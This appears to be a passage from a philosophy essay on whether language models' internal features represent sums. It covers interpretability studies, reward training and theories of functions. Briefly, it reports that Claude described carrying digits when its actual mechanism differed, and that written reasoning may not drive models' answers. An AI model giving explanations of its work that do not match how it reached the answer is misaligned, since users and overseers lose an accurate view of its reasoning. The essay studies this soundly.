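Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that pre-training is sometimes enough. People can describe the same state of the world in many ways, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking that state than by memorizing the descriptions. Training should therefore favour internal states that track the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on the moves in games of Othello. It developed internal states that tracked which squares held the current player's pieces, which held the opponent's and which were empty. When researchers changed the state for one piece from the opponent's to the player's, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect language models to develop such states only in limited domains, because most text doesn't follow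 rules as strict as a game's.

The moves in Othello-GPT's training data obeyed the rules of Othello, so predicting the moves didn't conflict with tracking the board. Arithmetic has equally strict rules, but people's written sums don't always obey them, so predicting what people write can conflict with adding correctly. Economy, like weight decay in the adding network, also explains a model's method rather than its task. The argument therefore gives good support to the idea that a sum can be an intermediate step in predicting text, but much less to the idea that pre-training makes correct addition a second task.

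Coelho Mollo and Millière mention one further route, in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Some research suggests that the model carries out a kind of optimization as it reads, and they think this could select internal states for a task that concerns the world. But the model picks up whatever the examples have in common. A prompt full of correct sums makes another correct sum more likely, and a prompt full of sums that leave out the carry makes the wrong answer 85 more likely by the same process.

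### Rewards from an answer key

For mathematics and programming, developers have largely replaced human ratings with automatic checks. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the dominant post-training method for reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. The reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches a stored answer and 0 otherwise (*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a reward of this kind and another for putting the output in the right format (*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning*, 2026).

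This changes the best possible policy for "36+59=". If the stored answer is 95 and the model answers with a single token, its expected reward is the probability it gives to 95. That is highest when 95 has a probability of 1, which leaves 0 for 85. The three texts that contained 85 no longer affect the best policy, and neither do signs earlier on the page that the writer is careless.

The most common learning rule, GRPO, compares several sampled answers to the same problem. Suppose the model answers "36+59=" eight times and gets seven right, so the average reward is 0.875. If we ignore a rescaling step, each right answer counts as 0.125 better than average and the wrong one as 0.875 worse, and training makes the right answer more probable and the wrong one less. If all eight answers are right, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A pre-trained model that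 already adds small numbers reliably will therefore get almost no training signal from small sums by themselves. Its additions will affect the reward mostly as steps in longer problems that it sometimes gets wrong.

If the answer key listed 85 by mistake, training would reinforce 85 just as readily as a correct answer, so the stabilizing factor is agreement with the key rather than correctness. The key is like the adding network's table of supplied answers, and the task is better described as *match the stored answer*. But suppose a program generates new sums and calculates each answer when it is needed. Then there is no stored list to match, and addition explains every reward the model gets, including rewards for sums that nobody has done before. The only other description left is *match what the program calculates*, which differs from addition only when the program makes an error. This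 is the best case so far for saying that the model has the function of adding. It still depends on people having built the program to add, which makes it hard to separate functions that come from training from functions that come from use.

The check covers only the final answer. DeepSeek-R1's rewards, for example, did not grade its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting it off at earlier and earlier points and recording how the predicted answer changes. It concludes that rewarding final answers is not enough to make the written steps causally important. So a model may write "36+59=95" and then give a rewarded answer that it would have given without that line. On Shea's theory, an intermediate sum helps explain the model's success only if the final answer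 depends on it. That dependence has to be checked for both written lines and internal features.

### Old features and a new task

Checked rewards come after pre-training, by which time a model may already have features that track sums. Researchers disagree about how much the rewards add. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that pre-trained models can already backtrack and check their own work, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. One argument for this view is that a model that never produces a correct solution by itself gets no reward to learn from. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that rewards can build new abilities by strengthening simple skills until the model can combine them in new ways. On both views, a skill as basic as adding small numbers would mostly predate the rewards.

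Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of public models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, ignoring differences below 0.00001. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rewards directly after pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. In two cases, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the unchanged weights frozen and got nearly the same model.

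These figures do not show that the features stayed the same. The changed weights were spread over nearly all of the models' weight matrices, and a feature is a pattern across many neurons, so changes to 14% of the weights could alter any feature or none. But if a feature for sums did stay exactly the same, could it still acquire a new function from the training?

On Shea's theory, later rewards don't need to change a feature for it to help explain how the model performs a task, because the task function belongs to the whole system and not to the feature. When a rat learns where the food is in a new maze, the reward stabilizes its journey to the food, and the place cells help to explain that journey even if they already worked in the same way. Similarly, if rewards stabilize a model's correct solutions to long problems, an old feature for sums can help to explain those solutions. This requires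 that the rewards changed or entrenched something the model does, and they may have done neither for small sums that the model always got right.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider two models with exactly the same weights. One was pre-trained and then fine-tuned for accuracy. The other was only pre-trained and reached those weights by an extraordinary coincidence. In their view, if a state in the first model got its connection to the world from fine-tuning, the matching state in the second model lacks that connection.

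On a historical theory, this seems right for the outputs. A sampled 85 would be a mistake in the first model, because training selected against it. In the second model it would only be an unusual continuation, or even a likely one if the writer was careless. But if both models first work out the sum and then use it to choose a token, *the sum is 95* describes the same step in the same method. The feature for sums can then have this content in both models, even though only the first has the task of getting the answer right.

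## Do the number features in language models represent sums?

Only by looking inside a language model can researchers tell whether it works out a sum on the way to choosing its next token.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which each have about six to eight billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

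At each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called its state. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the state for a number a is close to a weighted mix of nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are a cosine and a sine for each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a tenth of a turn, so 36 is at the same point as 6 and 96. A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this combination of one line and four circles a generalized helix.

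Adding angles works on these circles as it does in the adding network. For 36 + 59, it goes as follows.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Possible sums at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

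The straight line can separate 95 from 195. The smaller circles help to distinguish neighbouring sums, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the state at that number with one for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the real state raised it by 8.34, the nine-part helix by 7.21, the nine directions along which the states vary most by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal role. Removing the helix from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

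A helix for a + b also fits the state at the last token, where the model gives its answer. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mostly build this helix, and layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into scores for answers. So a stage between the inputs and the choice of token tracks the sum, as the argument for representing sums requires. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two input helices, and the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other models. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, a helix was also a worse substitute for the model's state than the nine directions of greatest variation, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

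### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes two parallel routes that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. On one route, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which matches neither route.

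Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) explain in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that the heuristics belong to individual neurons. One neuron may respond when the answer lies in a certain range, another when it leaves a certain remainder, and another when the two inputs are equal. The neurons find the answer only through their combined effect on the scores.

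Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, and the two accounts conflict less than they seem. A neuron that responds whenever the answer leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10 is responding to a position on the circle with period 10. The accounts differ over whether such pieces make up a single method. Shea's theory requires the components to carry out an algorithm, but many partial clues whose effects add up can also be an algorithm. Even the adding network reaches its answers through something like a vote among noisy neurons.

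### What does "the sum ends in 5" represent?

Researchers label a feature by what activates it. That label records a correlation, and several other conditions go with the same state:

- the sum leaves remainder 5 when divided by 10;
- the numeral for the sum ends in the digit 5;
- the next token probably ends in 5.

The exact sum is a poor candidate for what the feature represents. The feature is active for 85 and 105 as well as 95, and the model needs the separate estimate of size to choose between them. Treating the two routes as representing *the sum ends in 5* and *the sum is near 92* explains why the model needs both. If both represented *the sum is 95*, different amounts of noise would not explain why one distinguishes 95 from 96 but not from 85, while the other does roughly the reverse. A single circle in the adding network has partial content for the same reason.

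A model that uses heuristics may therefore still represent sums. One feature can represent a fact about a sum, and several together can represent which sum it is. To decide whether a feature represents the remainder, the numeral or the next token, we need to know what else it does.

### Shea's case for number

Shea faces a similar choice over the analogue magnitude system, which adults, infants and other animals use to judge roughly how many things there are. People can use it to compare the number of tones they hear with the number of objects in a picture. Its accuracy depends on the relative difference between the numbers, so 5 and 10 are easier to tell apart than either 5 and 6 or 15 and 20.

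There is evidence that one register in the parietal cortex keeps track of number for all these kinds of things. Its state for seven could represent *seven objects* when someone looks at a picture and *seven tones* when they listen, or it could represent *seven* in both cases. Shea imagines people who have learned, for money, to report the number of objects by pressing a button that many times, and the number of tones by moving a slider. A second register records whether the items are objects or tones and selects the kind of response. Shea argues that, with this division of labour, the first register represents number in general. An explanation that gave it a different content for each kind of item would leave out how the system uses the same states for both, and how it can compare one kind with the other.

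The history of learning also supports the view that the register represents number. Across many kinds of collection, choosing the larger one brought a larger reward, and number explains success in every case. The register's states also correlate somewhat with total surface area, which might explain success with pictures but not with tones, which have no surface area. When a wider range of situations stabilizes a mechanism, fewer conditions can explain its success in all of them.

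Shea also extends the content to cases that never came up during learning. Even if nobody encountered exactly seven things, the state for seven still represents seven, because it belongs to a series of states that all track number in the same way.

### Addition without a plus sign

The closest parallel in a language model is in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and a later stage turns 14 into February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and could have answered by moving six steps round it. It treats days of the week and hours of the day the same way.

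Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving part of the model's state from one question to another. When they moved the part for the sum from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from a question about six months after August to a written addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never became more likely to name a month. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because small sums leave the hundreds place unspecified. The states for sums of 9 and 21 had different effects, although both sums lead to September.

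The model often gets questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. In 63% of the tests that used wrongly answered questions, moving the state to an addition problem still produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In such a case, the model found the sum correctly but failed to turn 30 into June. If the state represented the model's answer instead, the result of the addition problem would have been wrong too.

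The mechanism also involves few neurons. Feucht and colleagues found 28 in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that write to the part of the state that carries the sum. When they switched these off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead reduced it only to 86%. All the neurons they identified for months and weekdays were among the 28. The neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even for months, which repeat every 12.

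Anthropic's researchers found similar reuse in Claude. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, a table of astronomical observations, the earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ended at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore contributes to the answer, although the model could also have predicted the year from another 1995 article cited in the same passage. The Transformer Circuits Thread article also reports that when the model calculates (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5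 push it towards outputting 9 but also feed into the steps that produce 27.

Naganna and colleagues compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, and found that some neurons were important in all three forms. When a model answered correctly in one form and wrongly in another, copying these neurons' activity from the correct run into the incorrect one fixed more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors. This is limited evidence of a shared method, because the activity comes from the second half of the model and may already contain the answer. If it does, copying it could fix an error whatever the cause. The shared neurons may also have different roles in different forms. Their heuristic labels matched exactly across all three forms in only 53.9% of cases for addition and 20% to 25% for the other operations, although the labels usually overlapped.

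### Does reuse select the sum?

If the content of a reused state has to explain its usefulness everywhere, then predictions about the next token do badly.

| Text | Model | Sum | What the model should output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59= | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95 | 95 |
| Volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1995 | 1995 |
| (4 + 5) × 3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9 | 27 |
| Six months after August | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | February |

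In the last two cases, the sum is not what comes next, because a later stage has to multiply it or turn it into the name of a month. The sum state therefore cannot represent *this token usually comes next* across its uses, whereas *the sum is 14* fits both a month question and a written addition problem. This also strengthens the reply to the mediation argument, because the later stages use the relation between sums and text differently in different contexts.

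The parallel with Shea's case is still imperfect. An animal that misjudges which collection is larger gets less food, whatever anyone believes about the collections, whereas a language model's loss depends on what someone wrote. In one of the Transformer Circuits Thread examples, a business table lists a cost of $26,880 followed by one of $35,820. The article describes this as an increase of $8,970, but that would give $35,850. Training on this table favours the number in the table over the sum. The feature for 6 + 9 helps predict the 35 in either case, presumably because 8,970 is nearly 9,000. Reuse can therefore give an intermediate state content about sums even though the model's task is still to predict text.

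The parallel also requires that the different uses helped to stabilize the mechanism. A trained model's use of the same neurons for months and written sums doesn't show this, because the neurons might have formed through written sums alone, with other uses appearing later as a side effect. During pre-training, any text in which the neurons make the actual next token more probable helps to keep them, so a wide range of texts has probably contributed, though none of these studies traced how the neurons developed.

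A theorem in Dalla Riva's *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the link between range and representation more precise. It concerns an encoding, which assigns an internal code to each situation that a text might be about. The lowest next-token loss achievable with an encoding is above the overall minimum exactly when the encoding gives the same code to situations that require different predictions in some training contexts.

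For example, suppose a shelf holds either 15 or 25 books, with equal probability. If the training contexts require only the last digit of the number, a model can treat the two cases alike without extra loss. If one context in ten requires the whole number, treating them alike adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss in those contexts and 0.069 to the average loss. More varied contexts therefore favour finer distinctions. Berke and colleagues found a similar effect in earlier simulations of perception, where selection for many tasks favoured more accurate representations than selection for one.

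This partly supports the argument from range. The theorem concerns which situations a model distinguishes, but it does not determine what a code is about, because renaming all the codes would leave the loss unchanged. The situations also include facts about writers. If some texts come from people who forget to carry, the best encoding has to distinguish those people from careful ones, as well as 95 from 85. The theorem also describes the best possible predictor, which gradient descent may not find. Dalla Riva adds that pressure for simplicity tends to remove distinctions that improve prediction only slightly.

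Periodic features can also come from text without any adding. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of every language model it examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in a body of text. The researchers then trained models with 300 million weights on altered text and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They scored the classifier on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

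| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4 |
| No two numbers visible to the model at once | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other passages | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

The periods remained visible in all four conditions, including the last, where the embeddings contained no usable information about the last digit. In the second condition, the model never had access to two numbers together, yet it still learned a good deal about last digits from the surrounding words. A helix in the embeddings is therefore poor evidence that a model represents sums. Better evidence comes from experiments such as those by Feucht and colleagues, who changed a state that had already combined two numbers and observed how the model used it.

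### Numerals or numbers?

The number 95 is written "95" in decimal and "5F" in hexadecimal, so whether its numeral ends in 5 depends on the notation, but the number leaves remainder 5 on division by 10 either way. In decimal, a numeral ends in 5 exactly when its number leaves that remainder, so correlation alone cannot show whether a feature represents the numeral's last digit or the number's remainder.

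Notation clearly affects which features form. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on written sums in different bases. With base 10, remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 were easy to read from the embeddings. With base 15, the same was true of 3, 5 and 15. With base 16, no remainders were readable above chance. The features could still be about numbers rather than numerals, since ink marks in decimal notation can be about a number, and so can states organized in tens. The periods are properties of the states that do the representing, so they don't settle what those states represent.

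The months provide better evidence. Neither the question "what month is six months after August?" nor its answer contains digits, but Llama still computes 14 in between. On Shea's theory, the sum explains the step to February directly. If the state instead represented the numeral "14", the explanation would be mediated, because having the right numeral leads to February only if that numeral stands for 14.

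How a model divides numerals into tokens also matters. Llama has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Like a one-hot row, the token for 95 does not show that the number ends in 5, so the model has to learn from text what 95 and 85 have in common. A feature for "ends in 5" therefore cannot simply detect a digit in the input, as it might in a model with a separate token for each digit.

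How numbers are split into tokens can also change the arithmetic a model has to do. Fu and colleagues trained models on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, with each token covering three digits. If the last three digits of the two numbers are 700 and 500, the last token of the answer is 200 and the model has to carry 1. Each output token is therefore a sum that wraps around at 1,000, with any carry added. These models learned features with periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every sum fitted into one token, the features varied with the learning rule and the random initialization. Those sums never wrapped around, so they fitted addition mod 1,000 and addition mod 1,111 equally well.

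A model that writes one digit at a time has to produce the 5 of 52 before the 2. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma4-12B does this when it adds or subtracts numbers below 100. They found 22 directions in the model's state, just before it starts to write, that largely control the answer. Nine of them mainly affect the digit it is about to write, and the other thirteen have little effect on that digit. When they gave the model activity along the nine directions from a problem with the answer 52, and activity along the thirteen from a problem with the answer 57, it still began with 5 but usually continued with 7. Across such pairs, the second digit matched the answer to the problem that supplied the activity along the thirteen directions in 77.6% of cases.

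So the model has the second digit available before it writes the first. Juan and colleagues go further and describe the thirteen directions as holding an abstract number, because numbers are arranged similarly there whether the model adds or subtracts, and whether the problem arrives as text or as an image. But the effect on the output is just as easy to explain if the directions represent *the second digit is 7*. When the two problems had the answers 52 and 67, the model wrote 57 in about half of the cases, taking the 5 from 52 and the 7 from 67.

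The images don't show whether the features represent numerals or numbers either, because they were pictures of written problems. A picture of five apples would have been a better test. Text and images also seem to use two registers with the same layout, rather than sharing one as objects and tones do in Shea's case. When the operation stayed the same, the directions that Juan and colleagues found for text recovered only 53.2% of the usual effect, averaged over both ways of swapping text and images. The figure rose to 91.4% after they rotated and rescaled one arrangement to fit the other.

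Even where sums are the best candidate for what features represent, this may hold only for numbers of a certain size. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that models with better internal access to information about numbers still could not reliably add longer ones, and their accuracy collapsed. A model might fail on longer numbers because it does not represent the numerals or because it does not apply the addition procedure to them. Neither failure means that its states for small sums lack content, because Shea requires a correlation to hold only throughout some region. But evidence that features represent the sum of 36 and 59 does not show that the same features represent the sums of twenty-digit numbers.

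## Should the functions come from training, or from designers and users?

Most people use a language model to get something like a sum or a working program, not to learn which token is likely to come next, and they judge the model by whether it gives them what they want. Iwan Williams argues in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) that this kind of use, rather than training, should determine what a model's internal states represent. (Etiological functions are functions that come from a thing's causal history, and metasemantics asks what gives a state its content.) The paper is an abstract for a talk at the July 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), whose *programme draft* lists it under Williams's name. It departs from the method of *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language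 Models?*, where Williams looked for a model's task in whatever had stabilized its dispositions.

Under the new proposal, an AI system has a deployment function to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token. If it completes "36+59=" with 85, it has failed, even if many writers make the same mistake. If a teacher uses the same chatbot to generate errors typical of pupils, 85 may be a success.

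### Can a part have a function that nobody knows about?

Content belongs to internal states, so Williams also needs functions for a system's parts. In an ordinary machine, the engineer chose each part for a purpose, but nobody chose the features of a trained network. Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of such networks therefore have no functions derived from intentions. On this view, such functions would require engineers to have beliefs about how the components work, which they lack.

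Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, but they could not have conceived of these structures. Williams holds that forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals contributed to what the concrete was for. In general, a component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. On this account, someone who trains a network to add would give its combined-angle features a function even if they had never heard of the method of circles.

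The example makes Hurshman's requirement look too strong, at least for physical effects. But a feature's function is supposed to be *carrying information about something*, and the definition doesn't determine what that something is. The combined-angle features carry information about the sum, the index of the answer token and a list of input pairs at once. To say which of these explains how the network adds, Williams still needs something like Shea's distinction between mediated and unmediated explanations. The deployment function supplies the task. If people use the network to add numbers, its task concerns numbers, and training alone could not establish that.

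Williams sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI and claims that deployment functions meet all three, while functions from training meet only two.

The requirement that both kinds of function meet most easily is a difference between working and malfunctioning. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is the role it plays in some capacity of the larger system. On this view, a part that stops playing that role has a different role and hasn't malfunctioned. Deployment functions avoid this problem because people expect the whole system to behave in a certain way, so a part that stops contributing to that behavior is malfunctioning. An account must also allow for misrepresentation, and it does so if a part can have the function of carrying information about something and fail to carry it.

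According to Williams, only deployment functions meet the remaining requirement, relevance to the explanations that researchers want. Researchers study the internals of AI models to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models. They want to know how a component helps with the task that people now use the model for, which may differ from what the component did for the model during training.

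### Do researchers care only about present use?

Much of the work on modular addition fits this description. Nanda and colleagues needed only the finished weights to delete the ten directions and measure the damage, so the same test would work on a network that nobody had trained. They also traced how the circles formed, but a supporter of Williams can treat training history as evidence about what a component does rather than as part of what gives it content.

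The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on data with some false answers are a harder case. Some of them had one group of neurons that added and another that stored the false answers. Suppose someone uses such a network to add, and it answers 71 for 10 and 20. The neurons that store 71 interfere with the addition people use the network for, so on Williams's definition they have no deployment function and apparently no content. Yet the natural explanation of the wrong answer is that these neurons encode an exception for that pair. A theory based on training allows this explanation, because training stabilized the answer 71.

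A supporter of Williams could reply that we don't need to assign content to these neurons, because someone repairing the network only has to know when they are active. But the same is true of the neurons that add. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic, for any feature that works against what people want from a model. Researchers who hope to predict failures most need to describe these features.

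Permanent faults are also a problem, because a component that never works contributes nothing, and it is not obvious how it can still have a function to fail at. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, raises a related problem for theories that base content on a system's current dispositions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. If content depends only on actual conditions, a blindfold would deprive a person's visual states of content. If content depends on standard conditions, something has to determine which conditions are standard, and Hundertmark argues that this is most plausibly design or past selection.

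Hundertmark criticizes two theories of biological functions, and Williams can accept that design sets the standard for an artifact as a whole. But design is less helpful as a standard for a feature the designers don't know exists. Suppose a fault permanently reverses one of the network's circles. To call that circle broken, rather than a part that never had a function, we have to compare it with how it worked before or with an intact copy of the network. That judgment therefore depends on some history, though not necessarily the history of training.

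### Three networks with the same weights

The two approaches differ most clearly over networks that are physically alike but have different pasts. Addition mod 12 is a convenient example, because Gromov gives a formula for the weights of an adding network, and it works for any p, prime or not. The network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. For inputs n and m, a neuron with frequency k has the activity

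[cos(2πkn/12 + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/12 + φ₂)]²

and its weight to each possible answer q is

cos(2πkq/12 + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

Each neuron has its own random phases φ₁ and φ₂. Squaring produces several waves, one of which depends on n + m. The condition on φ₃ makes that wave reinforce the right answer in every neuron. The other waves keep random phases, so they nearly cancel when there are many neurons. With equal numbers of neurons for the frequencies from 1 to 6, the reinforcing waves add up, in suitable units, to 6 for the right answer and to either 0 or −1 for each of the other eleven answers. A single frequency may not be enough when p is not prime. For example, for inputs 9 and 5, frequency 2 gives the wrong answer, 8, the same score as the right answer, 2.

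We can compare three such networks: one produced by training, one whose weights a builder calculated from the formula, and one that arose by chance. Gromov found that gradient descent reaches weights very close to the formula, though it tunes the phases somewhat better than a random draw does. If we idealize a little and suppose that the builder chose the same phases, the first two networks match exactly. The third is possible because Gromov draws the starting weights at random from a normal distribution, so an extraordinarily lucky draw could produce a finished adding network before any training. To rule out human intentions, we can suppose that a faulty disk wrote these numbers into a file that nobody has opened.

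On Shea's theory, the trained network can get a task function from learning, from design or from both, since the people who trained it meant it to add. The hand-set network never learned anything, so it can get a task function only from design, like Charles Babbage's difference engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical calculator. Shea describes the engine's parts as representations of numbers, and says that its movements make sense in the light of what the parts represent. The case that the hand-set network represents *numbers* is clearer than any that training alone could provide for the other network, because the builder intended sums and chose every weight for that purpose.

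The chance network has no task function on Shea's theory, so its features represent nothing. Philosophers discuss such cases using Swampman, an atom-for-atom duplicate of Donald Davidson that arises by chance, which Davidson imagined in 1987. Shea's answer is easier to accept for Swampman than it may sound, because functions can come from very recent history. Swampman would begin to acquire them as soon as its behaviour helped to keep it alive or it started to learn from feedback. The persistence clause doesn't apply to the network, because it isn't an organism, and the network doesn't learn, because its weights are fixed. Its features would therefore still represent nothing however long it added correctly.

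Many people will find that hard to believe. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a participant called Ramana considers hearts that also arose by chance. These hearts still pump, and Ramana thinks that anyone who denies them a function because they did not evolve has missed the point of caring about functions. On the deployment view, which falls between these two, the chance network has no function until somebody finds the file and uses it to add.

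| Network | Shea's theory | Deployment view |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Function from training, design or both | Function from design or use |
| Set by hand | Function from design | Function from design or use |
| Assembled by chance | No function | No function until someone uses it |

Shea's theory allows a network to acquire a task function without any change to its weights, so it shares whatever oddity there may be in the idea that opening a file could give its contents a meaning without changing a number. Suppose someone puts the chance network into training, and its weights are already those at which training would settle. Weight decay shrinks every weight by, say, 0.1% per step, and feedback from the training answers offsets the shrinkage. Without that feedback, the weights would fall to 37% of their size after 1,000 steps, and the network's scores, which vary with the cube of the overall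 size of its weights, would fall to about 5%. Feedback is now maintaining the network's confident right answers, as the learning clause requires, so the network would acquire a task function from learning.

### A clock and a musical instrument

A network can also be used for something other than what it was trained to do. Suppose people train a network to add mod 12, and someone later builds it into a device that tells what time it will be after a given number of hours. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. A musician uses another copy to transpose tunes, numbering the twelve notes from C = 0 to B = 11. Raising A, which is 9, by five semitones gives D, which is 2. The inputs 9 and 5 put the features into the same state in the time device, the transposing device and a plain adder.

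According to the historical view, that state still represents whatever training gave it the function of tracking, even though the network has left the laboratory. People have found new uses for it, as someone might use a thermometer to check whether a cake is done. Shea's design clause complicates this slightly. Using a network isn't designing it, but the clock as a whole is designed, and the network's features help explain how the clock performs its task.

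The deployment view seems to imply that the state means *it will be two o'clock* in the clock and *the new note is D* in the musician's device. The clock's first input would be a time and its second a length of time, while an adder's inputs are both just numbers. If a clockmaker and a musician sent their questions to the same copy of the model on a shared computer, the content of its features would change from one question to the next.

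However, Williams's definition depends on how a component contributes to the system's function, and that contribution could be the same in every device. The features may track the sum in both cases, which helps the clock give the right time and the musician find the right note. Only the output token would then stand for an hour or a note.

The night when clocks jump from two to three helps to decide between these readings. Two hours after one o'clock is then four o'clock, but the network answers 3. If the features represent the hour, they misrepresent it, but if they represent the sum, they are correct and the mistake is in using a sum to tell the time that night. A clockmaker would probably leave the network alone and add a correction after it. Similarly, Llama's mistakes about months often came from a later step and not from the sum. This favours keeping the same content across uses. It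 also answers much of the worry that content would vary with every user, at least for features in the middle of the network.

A user's interest in a pattern doesn't put that pattern into the network either. On the circle for frequency 5, each step is a rise of five semitones, which gives the order C, F, B♭, E♭ and so on. This is the circle of fifths read backwards, and neighbouring keys on it share all but one of their notes. Finding this circle in the weights would not show that the network had learned harmony, because the network would have such a circle even if it had only ever been used to tell the time. Like the network that adds mod 113, it never uses how near two points are to each other, so it has no content about related keys on either the deployment view or Shea's.

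### Egan's mathematical content

According to Frances Egan, a computational theory of a mechanism specifies a mathematical function, a rule from inputs to outputs, that the mechanism computes whatever its history and surroundings. On this view, neither training nor use determines what the mechanism computes. For example, suppose we group a mechanism's physical states into types and assign a number to each type. The mechanism adds if the states assigned n and m reliably cause the state assigned n + m. Egan calls the assigned numbers the mechanism's mathematical content.

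Egan treats content about the mechanism's surroundings as part of a gloss, which connects the computation with the ability that people want to explain. People's interests help determine which gloss is appropriate. David Marr's theory of early vision, for example, describes a mechanism that smooths the pattern of light on the retina and calculates where brightness changes sharply. In our world, sharp changes often come from the edges of objects, so it helps to say that the mechanism detects edges. In a world where light behaved differently, the mechanism would perform the same calculation, but *edge* might be the wrong word for what it found.

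This gives a simple account of all the cases so far. The three networks compute the same function, so the chance network adds as the others do. The clock and the musician's device also add mod 12, and talk of hours and notes is a gloss that suits their users. Arithmetic seems to suit Egan's view best, because its mathematical content is a sum, which is what people want to say the features represent. In vision, the contents that interest scientists most are edges and objects, which Egan leaves to the gloss.

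But Egan's account of the adder depends on an assignment of numbers to states, so the relabelling argument applies to it too. For example, if token n stands for 2^n, the mechanism that adds mod 12 multiplies mod 13. Egan can accept that the mechanism computes both functions. The choice of *sum* over *product* then depends on what people want to explain, just as the choice of *edge* did in vision. Only the pattern that the assignments share is independent of people's interests.

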